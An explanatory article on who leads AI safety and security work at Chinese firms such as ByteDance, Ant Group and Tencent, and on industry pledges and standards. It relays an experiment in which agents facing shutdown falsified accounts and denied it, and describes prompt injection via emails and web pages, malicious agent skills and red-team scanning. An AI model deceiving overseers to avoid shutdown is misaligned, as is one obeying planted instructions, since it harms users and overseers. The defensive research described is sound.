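# Who leads AI security and safety at Chinese technology companies

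## Chinese AI safety units, the 2024 commitments and national standards

China's big technology companies have teams that protect AI systems from attackers, check the systems' output and try to make models behave as people intend. The main companies are ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Ant Group, a payments and finance company; Tencent, which runs WeChat; Qihoo 360, an internet security firm; Alibaba, which began in online shopping; Baidu, which began in search; and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment. There are also younger firms that mainly build models, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun.

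In December 2024 all seven large companies, ByteDance through its cloud arm, promised to designate a leader responsible for AI safety, but they did not promise to name that person publicly. Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue. But the public record of who leads the work is still patchy, partly because of terminology.

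### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses "safety/security" in his newsletter ChinAI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. The official English text of its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) mostly translates *anquan* as "security and safety". In the Chinese text, each company should appoint an *anquan fuzeren*, a person responsible for *anquan*. An existing head of information security would fit that description, and arguably the manager of content moderation would too.

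The term "AI safety" covers at least four different jobs at Chinese technology companies. Security laboratories do one of them, protecting AI systems from attack, which is close to ordinary cybersecurity. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built AI Infra Guard, a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. The speech-technology company iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and runs penetration tests, in which its own staff try to break in. Both examples come from *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a survey of AI safety governance in industry by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

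Moderation and compliance staff screen content for the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the CAC's local offices acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. According to the law firm Merits & Tree, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and digital fingerprint matching during the campaign, Zhipu built a moderation model for several kinds of media, and Huawei's app store began checking whether generative AI services had registered and labelled their output. The law firm also lists MiniMax for blocking users who wanted help writing viruses and phishing software, which many people outside China would classify as cybersecurity.

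Fraud prevention grew out of finance. In December 2024, Ant's technology arm, Ant Digital Technologies, presented a detector for face-swapping fraud that was more than 98% accurate on several test datasets. A risk-control team can detect forged faces without understanding why a language model gives a particular answer.

Alignment means making a model behave as people intend and stay within the limits they set. It happens largely in training, so it falls to the people who train the model or to researchers working beside them. Developers fine-tune a model on safe answers, or show it pairs of good and bad answers so that it learns the difference. They can also have a second model score several answers to one question and reinforce the best. Some companies publish alignment research. In January 2025 a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy showed that a debate between two strong models can make a weaker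 model a better supervisor. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that evaluates AI safety in China and publishes an annual report on it, summarised the result in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety (the safety of the most capable general-purpose models) in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. But the research groups are concentrated at universities, as EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) notes, so the best-known alignment researchers in China may well not work for a company.

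In practice, teams work across these categories. For its assistant Zhixiaobao, Ant built a "safety fence" that classifies a user's intent, mood and topic. Engineers usually call this a guardrail, a component that checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks the unsafe ones. The same guardrail can both satisfy the content regulator and stop an attacker.

The people who do this work may have little influence across their companies. CAICT found that large companies usually place AI *anquan* under one business department, although managing AI systems also involves IT, research and development, and legal compliance. As CAICT puts it, small departments struggle to move large groups. The finding deserves weight because Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu are among the companies that CAICT thanks for helping with the report. CAICT adds that Tencent and Alibaba have set up organisations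 for AI safety governance, but gives no names.

### The December 2024 commitments

The promise to designate a leader comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) launched on 24 December 2024. The industry ministry guides the alliance, and CAICT provides its secretariat. Signing is voluntary and nobody enforces the commitments, but Singer (2025) argues in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the ministry's backing still gives them weight. He points out that AIIA working groups drew up recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, which later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

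Under Commitment I, a signatory agrees to set up a safety team or an equivalent structure, designate the responsible leader, and have specialists assess risks throughout development and deployment. It also agrees to define its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions with open-source releases. The company decides how senior the leader is, whom they report to and whether to name them publicly.

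Commitment II covers red teaming, or attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. Specialists should do this before a company releases or updates a model. For large models, they should also test reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. No clause requires the company to hold back a model that fails.

An existing cybersecurity department could handle Commitments III and IV with little change. Under Commitment III, companies watch for data poisoning (the planting of harmful material in training data), encrypt operational data and restrict access to it. Under Commitment IV, they monitor the underlying hardware and software, run regular penetration tests, and have an incident plan that makes clear who is accountable. Commitment V is to disclose safety measures and inform the public of a model's capabilities, limitations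 and risks. Commitment VI is to do frontier safety research, including on bias and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools and acting in other software), and to share the findings.

Seventeen companies initially signed the commitments, including Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Qihoo 360. ByteDance signed through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, so it is unclear whether the commitments bind model developers elsewhere in the group. The model start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed. The other six signatories were iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 4Paradigm, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

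Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun are missing from the list of signatories to the 2024 commitments. Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): Honor, Vivo, ZTE and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. CAICT still gave the total as 22 in January 2026, so Moonshot and StepFun had almost certainly not signed by then. StepFun's absence, at least, does not show indifference to safety, since its co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus of July 2025, in which Chinese and foreign scientists called on frontier developers to provide assurance that their systems are safe.

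In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Singer found enough shared wording to think that these commitments directly inspired the AIIA's version. Both include red teaming, transparency and internal safety structures. The Chinese text has more on data and infrastructure and adds the line on open source, but it lacks thresholds. The Seoul signatories committed to working out which risks would be unacceptable and, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. An early forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, described this as basically a promise to write responsible scaling policies, in which a developer ties further progress to safeguards.

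A written threshold gives a head of safety much stronger grounds for refusing a release than a baseline that the company chooses for itself, with no stated consequence for missing it. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive at a time when it wanted to look supportive of AI.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at the Seoul summit. By early 2025, Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) judged in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of them had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025, but also called compliance patchy worldwide.

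### What companies disclosed, and a quarrel about it

CAICT did follow up. It asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. (Preparedness is work on the severe risks that more capable models may bring, such as help with biological or chemical weapons.)

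The signatories' disclosures were published on a CAICT and AIIA website in July 2025. Eighteen companies took part, which suggests that four of the 22 signatories had disclosed nothing. The site lists 43 practices, on subjects from team structures and risk baselines to red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries brief and fairly generic, with no detailed insight into individual companies. Neither its account nor CAICT's names a responsible executive, although these disclosures were the most likely place for the designated leaders to appear.

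In a review published in October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had a published result by launch day. Seven of the nine developers had signed the AIIA commitments; the other two were Moonshot and StepFun. This is poor transparency, but it does not prove that companies skip the tests, since they may run them privately. It is also not clearly a breach of the commitments, because many of the releases may predate them and a company can meet the wording of Commitment V by describing a model's risks in general terms without publishing scores.

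CAICT also tests models itself. Its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to the older categories. But CAICT has traditionally published results without saying which model got which score, so scores cannot be traced to any company's safety team. Concordia AI runs tests too. According to headlines in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving in early 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

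Sources disagree about a second version of the commitments, which CAICT and other CnAISDA members presented on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This framework keeps the first five commitments and adds a seventh, on international cooperation. The sixth now covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and no longer mentions agents or robots. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek and other key players were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader replied below their article that this was highly misleading. According to the reader, the "second round" was only the AIIA's plan for future work, companies had not signed it because it was not yet time to, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the original pledges.

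The reply looks right on the main point. The framework's preamble presents the members of CnAISDA as making the pledge, and CnAISDA's founding members are research institutions and think tanks. The published text doesn't list any companies, so DeepSeek wasn't left off a list, and Concordia AI reported that the July website still showed all 17 original signatories. However, "work plan" understates the document, which is a complete set of promises written as a code of conduct. The reply's claim about DeepSeek's own disclosure also needs better support, because CAICT's report gives the number of companies that took part but not their names.

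Thirteen companies signed the AIIA's next pledge, on agent safety, in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which gives neither their names nor the terms. That winter and spring, Chinese officials issued several warnings about OpenClaw, an agent that was spreading fast in China, including one that hidden instructions in web pages could make it leak data. In response, the AIIA focused on the cloud providers that host such agents, collecting good practice from them and running security tests. In July, the Internet Society of China got 31 companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, to sign a pact on personal data in agents (ChinaAET, 2026).

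### How companies feed into standards

AI safety standards are harder for companies to ignore than pledges, and many of China's come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The clearest case of company involvement is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, which belongs to a group of standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Alex Colville's *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), these standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it every month and guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values".

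Colville counts ten of the 17 original AIIA signatories as contributors to these standards. He does not say which ten, so the count does not show whether any particular company's safety unit took part or who represented it.

Colville infers from the overlap that *anquan* probably means much the same in the AIIA pledge as in the standards, where it refers to a Party-led effort that puts political security first. He disputes the view of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks the official term has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. The ten shared names do not settle this, because a company can easily run a compliance team for the standard and a separate research group for severe risks, and sign both documents in good faith.

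Colville's argument about leverage is stronger. Nobody can legally launch a model in China without first filing it with the CAC and meeting the regulator's standards. The people who prepare that filing therefore do work that a launch legally depends on, and nothing in the AIIA text gives a safety team comparable leverage. Of the four jobs, content screening has the clearest legal leverage over a release.

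It also affects the models themselves. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's gave stock replies about government policy, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes, along with government-sponsored ones. He reached the DeepSeek model through a foreign hosting service, which suggests at least some of its restraint comes from training rather than a filter on the company's own app.

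Companies hold no senior seats at the top of the standards system. TC260 set up a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. The vice-chairs are Zhang Zhen of CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team; Wei Kai of CAICT; Sheng Xiaobao of the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security; and Hou Yuanwei of the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Company staff can still influence standards as drafters, working under officials and state researchers. The group's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails and a way of grading the maturity of an organisation's AI security. The grading scheme could affect company structure by giving managers a reason to put somebody clearly in charge.

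On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions also issued measures requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). CAICT is leading the development of an industry standard that will specify how companies organise risk management. An ethics committee is different from a safety team, so a company with both may have two people who could reasonably be called the responsible leader.

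The individual standards sit under TC260's governance framework, which sorts AI risks and matches them with countermeasures. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, released in September 2024, opens with principles that prioritize innovation as well as risk prevention. In January 2025, TC260 followed it with a draft plan for 24 current and future standards. Version 2.0 of the framework appeared in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026.

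It is unclear what part companies played in writing the framework. The experts who explained the first version in a journal overseen by the state evaluation centre came from four institutions, all of them state bodies or universities. This is weak evidence about who drafted it, because company engineers could have supplied text without being asked to interpret it in public. It is also unclear which companies contributed to versions 2.0 and 3.0. The companies' internal safety structures keep changing, and within weeks of version 3.0, Concordia AI was reporting on a new safety department at ByteDance.

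## ByteDance and Ant Group

ByteDance's new department, Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, is part of Seed, the lab that the company set up in 2023 to develop its large models. Yan Lin (严林) heads the department and reports to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui (吴永辉). Both names come from an internal email that the state-backed newspaper The Paper reported on 13 October 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) summarised the email in English the same day. The news site ifeng (凤凰网) still described Yan as the head on 2 November, in *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026).

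### What the department does

The first staff come from Seed's Responsible AI team and part of the Chat team, which tunes models for conversation. Zheng (郑) points out in *字节Seed单设安全部门*, on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, that ByteDance has not published how many people come from each team or how they will divide the work.

According to the email, the department will write model specifications (descriptions of how a model should behave), do alignment training, run safety evaluations, build protective systems and monitor risks. These jobs cover most of a model's life, from shaping its behaviour during development and testing what it can do to dealing with attacks and abnormal behaviour after launch. Zheng suspects that ByteDance combined them so that test results would lead to changes in training or the product more quickly.

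The email singles out two areas of risk. One is severe misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which the "preparedness" half of the name refers to. Chinese officials had raised similar worries shortly before. A Concordia AI headline from 10 September 2026 reads "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks".

The other area is agents, which the department should keep within what people intend and have authorised. An agent with broad permissions may delete a file if it misreads a request, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. ByteDance has an obvious commercial reason to care about this. Seed2.1, which it released in June 2026, can handle files, call tools, write code and set up the environment to run it. ByteDance offers the model in its chatbot Doubao, in its coding tool TRAE and through its cloud arm. Doubao had 382 million active users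 that month, according to the research firm QuestMobile, though Zheng notes that not all of them use agents.

The CAC and other agencies had already issued guidance on agents in May 2026. It gives users the right to know about an agent's autonomous decisions and to have the final say over them. It also bars agents from acting beyond their authorisation and calls for attack detection and third-party evaluation. Zheng sees an overlap between the guidance and the new department's duties but does not think regulation alone explains the reorganisation.

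On 14 October, Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), the advertisement covers safety training at different stages of model development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools to monitor and explain model behaviour, and test environments for agents. Seed also promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams.

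That would be a serious commitment if ByteDance keeps it, since safety researchers need a lot of computing power to train and attack large models repeatedly, but the promise comes from a job advertisement. AsiaOne's account doesn't include the number of chips or the share of Seed's total, and "comparable" could refer to the whole team or to each researcher. The department's size is also unclear, because the ten recruits will join an unknown number of transferred staff.

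### Yan Lin's earlier work

Yan came to the job from ByteDance's chatbot products. In September 2026, the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) described Yan as the leader of the Alignment team for the Doubao language model, with a master's degree from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology (*独家解读丨字节 Seed 大调整，分支背后谁在操盘？*). Yan was also the legal representative of a company connected with Doubao, but that is a formal position and weak evidence of anyone's daily work.

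Seed had reorganised in August 2026, creating departments for pretraining data, reinforcement learning, office products and chat products. Zhu Wenjia (朱文佳), who led Seed before Wu, headed the chat department. Under Zhu, Yan ran the branch for Doubao and its overseas version, Dola, and took over another manager's staff. The branch worked on search answers, conversation quality, personalisation and safety, while keeping down the cost of running the models. Some of these other goals can easily conflict with safety.

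The October change gave Yan a department devoted to safety and alignment, and removed Zhu from the reporting line between Yan and Wu. It is unclear whether Yan also kept the chat branch. If so, Yan would be responsible both for making Doubao attractive and for checking that it is safe.

Experience in alignment does not necessarily include work on severe risks, because in a chatbot team alignment can largely mean tuning a model towards answers that users like. ByteDance Seed lists a "Lin Yan" as the last of eight authors on an April 2025 paper about choosing training data to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. No source confirms that this is the same person, but it probably is, because the subject fits and the list seems to put given names first (a co-author, Yu Yue, appears in Leiphone's article as Seed's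 岳宇).

Yan's influence also depends on Wu's position. Wu, a former vice-president of Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025 to run foundational research and reported to the chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025). Zhu still led Seed at the time. After October 2025, Zhu reported to Wu instead of Liang, according to *字节Seed大重组*, a commentary on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). If Wu still reports to Liang, Yan is two levels below the chief executive.

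Yan may not have been the first person in charge of AI *anquan* at Seed. According to a translated report on the investor site Webull, Seed appointed separate leaders for "AI security" and other exploratory work in the August reorganisation. The "AI security" leader could have been Yan, the head of the Responsible AI team or somebody else.

### Is it China's first?

The Paper reported that Seed was the first frontier AI lab in China to set up a standalone safety and alignment department. Several outlets repeated this, including Yicai Global in *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), which credits The Paper. However, *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险*, in Securities Times (证券时报), attributes the claim to ByteDance itself. All the reports may therefore go back to the company, so the repetition adds little support for the claim.

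The claim rests on the argument that other Chinese model teams mostly leave safety and alignment to company-wide compliance systems. Yang (杨, 2026) relays this argument in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* but gives no examples from other companies.

Read broadly, the claim is wrong, because Tencent's Zhuque Lab was already checking AI systems for vulnerabilities, Ant had an AI safety lab by July 2026, and Seed itself had a Responsible AI team. The claim is more plausible if it means that Seed is the first Chinese lab building frontier models to have a separate department for both alignment and severe risks, with a head who reports to the head of the lab. That is hard to confirm from outside because companies disclose so little about their internal structure. Having such a department is also little evidence of the quality of the work, since a start-up whose safety researchers sit beside the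 people training its models could do good alignment work without one.

The department fits the December 2024 pledge to have a safety team with a designated leader, though it came almost two years later and ByteDance had signed only through its cloud arm. None of the reports describes Yan as the designated leader.

### Power over releases

It is not publicly known whether Yan can delay or stop a release. According to Zheng, ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department takes part in release reviews, can demand more tests or can suspend a feature. Zheng contrasts this with the capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

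Seed's known structure suggests that people other than Yan hold most of the power to release models. In August, the office products department under Qin Yujia (秦禹嘉) became responsible for integrating and releasing agentic models, according to Leiphone. Webull describes a similar role for Zhu's department with dialogue models. Yan is now a peer of Qin and Zhu. Internal rules might give Yan a veto, but if they don't, a dispute over a launch would presumably go to Wu, who is also responsible for how fast Seed's models improve.

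Huang Wenhao (黄文灏), who led model evaluation at Seed, has left, making it even harder to tell who judges whether a model is ready. ifeng interprets the new department as part of a wider shift in evaluation from a single post to several engineering stages. Yan is now responsible for safety evaluation and cooperation with outside evaluators. The rest of Huang's work may have gone to several people.

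Outside testing could make up for some of this. Seed said it would seek independent tests and work with universities and research institutions. If the testers get access before launch and may publish their findings, ByteDance would find it harder to ignore a bad result, whatever Yan's rank. Tests after launch, or under a confidentiality agreement, would be a much weaker check.

### The AI Data and Safety department

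Another ByteDance department with *anquan* in its name seems to do mostly different work. On 11 August 2026, ifeng's *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026) relayed a report that the company had created an AI Data and Safety department under Wang Yinglei (王赢磊, also known as Adam Wang). Wang previously headed platform responsibility and the livestreaming business at TikTok.

Wang's department is on the same level as Seed, Flow and Douyin, which are among ByteDance's main divisions. TMTPost's commentary also calls Yan's department "first-level", but that refers to the first level within Seed. On paper, Wang is therefore Wu's counterpart and more senior than Yan.

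Wang's department brings together several data teams, including a global data team from 2023, the group's central data platform and Flow's AI data platform. The merger began in early June 2026, and ByteDance was still working out the structure in August. The department supplies data for all the company's large models. It sets standards, finds and buys data, produces synthetic data, cleans the data and checks its quality. TechNode lists much the same duties in English. Neither article mentions testing models for dangerous behaviour or training them to behave safely.

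ByteDance has a commercial reason to put so much weight on data. At a Seed meeting in late July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, ruled out distillation (training a model on another model's output). That makes the company more dependent on data that it collects, buys or generates itself.

The "safety" in the name may refer to data security, such as protecting personal information, or to removing illegal content. ByteDance may also have added broader duties since August. In any case, data work can matter for severe risks, because a developer can remove hazardous texts before training so that a model knows less about making biological weapons. The people who clean the data would have to do this. At ByteDance they could work for Wang, or for Li Chenggang (李成刚), who heads Seed's own pretraining data department. It is unclear how Yan would get either of them to apply such a filter.

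### Wei Tao and Chen Liang at Ant Group

Two people at Ant Group hold senior technical posts in security, with similar titles. Wei Tao (韦韬) is a vice-president of the group and its chief technology security officer. Chen Liang (陈亮) is chief technology officer of Ant's security division, 蚂蚁大安全.

The trade publication 数据猿 (Data Yuan) gave Wei's titles in an interview tied to an April 2026 summit in Fuzhou. Wei also chairs 蚂蚁密算, an Ant company that specialises in processing data in a protected form that even the platform's administrators cannot see. He told the interviewer that a complex analysis of one terabyte of protected data took 1.21 times as long as with unprotected data. He sits on China's national data expert advisory committee, where he works on rules for sharing public data, which are not closely related to AI safety standards.

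Wei's concerns go beyond data leaks. He described an experiment in which researchers told agents that their company might fail and that the agents would then be shut down. According to Wei, every leading agent began to falsify the accounts and denied it when questioned. The interview does not identify the experiment, so it is hard to check whether every leading agent did this. He also argued that agents lose track of their original purpose as they add one fix after another.

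His remedy comes from software engineering. Experts write a specification for a task in a format called HopSpec, which allows only loops, branches and steps in sequence. Because the program cannot jump, an agent cannot skip a required check. Ordinary code handles fixed procedures, and a language model handles the parts that need judgement. This approach looks well suited to a hospital or bank that knows in advance which checks it needs. It offers less protection if nobody thought to write down a necessary check, or if the model makes a bad decision within a permitted step.

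Chen's work is closer to payments. At a Shanghai conference in September 2026, Chen said that most of the security methods Ant developed for Alipay, its payment service, still apply to agents (Caijing 财经网, *蚂蚁大安全CTO陈亮：智能体商业规模化落地时，安全需要解决的核心问题是信任*, 2026). But a customer may now be absent when an agent buys something, and may have given it much wider authority than an ordinary direct debit allows. Ant therefore has to check whose agent it is, what the customer wanted, what the agent may do and whether the final transaction matches.

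A CTO does not necessarily head a division, so Chen's title does not show who runs Ant's security division as a whole. Wei's and Chen's titles also do not show whether either reports to the other.

One published biography of Chen very probably describes a different person with the same name. In July 2026, the technology site IT Home (IT之家) called Chen a vice-president of Ant and CTO of the security division, then added a biography from "public internet material". It describes a former newspaper reporter who joined Alipay in 2008, worked in branding and public affairs, and is now Ant's senior vice-president and chief marketing officer. The jobs and ranks differ, and journalism and marketing would be an unusual background for someone running security technology. No source settles the matter, but the biography should not count as evidence about the security chief.

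### How Ant checks agents

Ant's AI Safety Lab (or AI Security Lab, since *anquan* can mean either) builds guardrail models. In July 2026 it released SingGuard-NSFA, which is designed to detect dangerous behaviour before an agent acts. TechNode's *Ant Group unveils AI safety models for agents and multimodal systems* (2026) lists the main targets: prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material the agent reads), theft of sensitive data, malicious code, excessive use of resources and misuse of permissions. For example, if an agent opens an email containing a hidden instruction to send a customer file to a stranger, the guardrail should flag the danger before the agent sends the file.

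The model comes in four sizes, from 0.8 billion to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Small models suit this job because the checking model has to run alongside the agent without slowing it much. Ant says each judgement takes about 50 milliseconds, so checking 100 actions would add roughly five seconds to a task. The company can release such a model openly, and other developers can then use it to check agents that Ant did not build.

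SingGuard-NSFA covers 185 scenarios in 28 subcategories and 133 languages, and Ant's evaluation set has nearly 100,000 samples. TechNode does not report how many attacks the model misses or how often it blocks harmless actions, both of which a company would need to know when choosing a guardrail. The lab also described SingGuard, a related safety model for several kinds of media. TechNode names nobody at the lab.

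Another Ant product, APASS, checks who an agent is and whom it represents. Ant launched it on 11 September 2026 to register agents' identities, keep verifying them and store evidence for later disputes. Caijing reported that more than a million agents had connected to it by then, but only 110,000 were active. APASS can catch an agent that behaves harmlessly but works for an impostor, while the other product can catch hidden instructions that even a properly registered agent might follow.

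Both products control what agents do after they are deployed. That makes sense for a payments company, whose losses come from bad transactions. It is unclear who at Ant decides whether the group's own models are safe enough to release. Neither Wei, in the interview, nor Chen, in the reported remarks, mentions having a part in that decision.

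## Tencent and Qihoo 360

At Tencent, it is easier to find out who leads AI security research than who is responsible for the safety of the company's models. Zheng Xing heads Zhuque Lab (朱雀实验室), which specialises in AI security. Yang Yong (杨勇) heads the Security Platform Department, which set up the lab in 2019. *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from June 2026, gives both job titles in its list of contributors (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

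Older reports also list Yang in this post. In April 2026, Tencent Zhuque Lab's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* quoted "Coolc" as head of the department. Coolc is probably Yang's online name, because otherwise the department would have changed heads within two months.

It is less clear whom Yang reports to. The most likely candidate is Lu Shan (卢山), a senior executive vice-president who runs the Technology and Engineering Group. Yang's department protects systems across the company, so it would fit in that group, but Tencent's undated profile, *LU Shan*, does not mention the department.

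### Committees and the Hunyuan models

Tencent also has two committees for this work under a group-level Technical Committee, according to its environmental, social and governance report for 2025 (Tencent, 2026). The Security Technology Committee meets every month and can take serious problems to a committee of senior executives. The AI Technical Committee assesses the security of AI projects and oversees working groups on evaluation and trustworthy AI. Its members lead AI work in Tencent's business groups, so they understand the projects well but may be judging work that they or close colleagues are responsible for.

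Tencent describes these committees without naming their chairs. It introduced standard procedures for developing, testing and deploying models in 2025, and its AI principles mention "safety red lines". Tencent does not explain in the report what those red lines are or who can stop a model that crosses one.

The Hunyuan models belong to a different part of the company. Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), who came from OpenAI, became chief AI scientist in December 2025 and reported directly to Tencent's president, Martin Lau, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). Yao's responsibilities have since grown. In March 2026 Tencent broke up its ten-year-old AI Lab and moved some of the staff to the Hunyuan team, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026). In July Tencent merged its language and multimodal teams into a single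 foundation-model department under Yao.

By September, Tian Yonglong (田永龙) was in charge of Hunyuan's multimodal models and reported to Yao, while Bo Liefeng (薄列峰) and Wang Di (王迪) ran the department's operations (DoNews, *消息称田永龙被纳入腾讯总裁办公室*). None of the four has a title that mentions safety. Tencent may well have a more junior alignment lead, but none is named in the public record. Yao is the most senior person clearly responsible for how Hunyuan behaves, because Yao's department trains it, but making the model safe is not Yao's main job.

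Zhuque is also separate from Tencent's other well-known security laboratories, Xuanwu and Keen. Keen is known for finding flaws in cars, including Tesla's. Xuanwu uses AI to find vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Its system, Atuin, solved 1,265 of the 1,506 tasks (84%) on one level of the CyberGym benchmark, according to the lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*. Atuin ran on GLM-5.1, a model from Zhipu. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the model with different software around it, so a security team can make a model much better at finding flaws without retraining it.

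The division between the labs isn't strict. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Vghost* describes a flaw that an AI system found in the Linux operating system, which is the kind of work Xuanwu does. It is unclear who currently heads Xuanwu or Keen, and neither lab's research shows who approves Hunyuan releases.

### What AI-Infra-Guard checks

Zhuque's main public product is the open-source scanner AI-Infra-Guard. By June 2026 it covered 75 kinds of AI component, up from the 30 in CAICT's 2025 survey. Yang and colleagues divide an agent's weak points into four layers and use a different method for each, because a rule for identifying outdated servers can't be used to test whether a model will give dangerous advice.

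The scanner's first layer covers infrastructure, such as the servers that run models. It identifies the software and its version, then checks them against 1,443 rules about known vulnerabilities. If it recognises the software but can't find the version, it reports the possible flaws anyway. It therefore misses fewer flaws but raises more false alarms, so users have to check which warnings apply.

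AI-Infra-Guard also checks the tools that an agent can use. Many agents reach files and databases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A tool may behave quite differently from its description, and no fixed rule can reliably detect this. AI-Infra-Guard therefore uses a language model to study the project, check its code for flaws and then review its own findings to remove mistakes. It similarly checks "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability, much as an extension does for a browser.

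The third layer is the behaviour of a finished agent. A testing agent talks to it, first to find out what it can do and then to look for four problems: leaking data, misusing tools, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and letting users see or do things they shouldn't. Where possible, the tester looks for hard evidence, such as a planted code word in the reply. It stops looking for a problem once it has confirmed one case, which saves money but means the test shows only whether an agent can fail, not how often.

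The last layer is the underlying model. A model may refuse a harmful request many times and then answer a slightly different version, so the scanner makes many attempts and a second model judges the answers to produce a failure rate. This is the only layer where the scanner measures alignment directly. The scan doesn't improve alignment, so if Hunyuan did badly, somebody in Yao's department would have to change its training.

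The order runs from evidence that a simple rule can check to evidence that takes judgement. Users can run each check separately, so they don't have to follow this order. Yang and colleagues say future work could feed the results of one layer into the next.

Yang started the project and proposed automated tests for agents' "loss of control", which here covers tool misuse and agents exceeding their permissions. People who worry about severe AI risks often use the phrase for a system that humans can no longer correct or shut down. A test for the first problem could give early warning of the second, but an agent that respects its permissions in a short test might behave differently when it has more to gain.

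### What Zhuque's reports found

Zhuque Lab has also used its tools on Tencent's own products. In September 2025, it reported more than 4,000 security risks and coding flaws in thousands of MCP projects from public marketplaces and Tencent's internal businesses. The lab didn't break down the total in its summary, so it is hard to tell how many of the flaws were Tencent's.

Zhuque's April 2026 study looked at nearly 50,000 skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw. Early in the year, attackers had placed 1,184 malicious skills there, which users installed about 247,000 times. ClawHub then added several security checks, and the obviously malicious skills largely disappeared. But Zhuque found one that had passed the checks and could give an attacker control of a user's computer. Each of its steps looked reasonable on its own, but AI-Infra-Guard flagged the combination.

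Unit 42, the research team of the American security firm Palo Alto Networks, supports the main finding. Between February and May 2026 it identified five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved after Unit 42 reported them.

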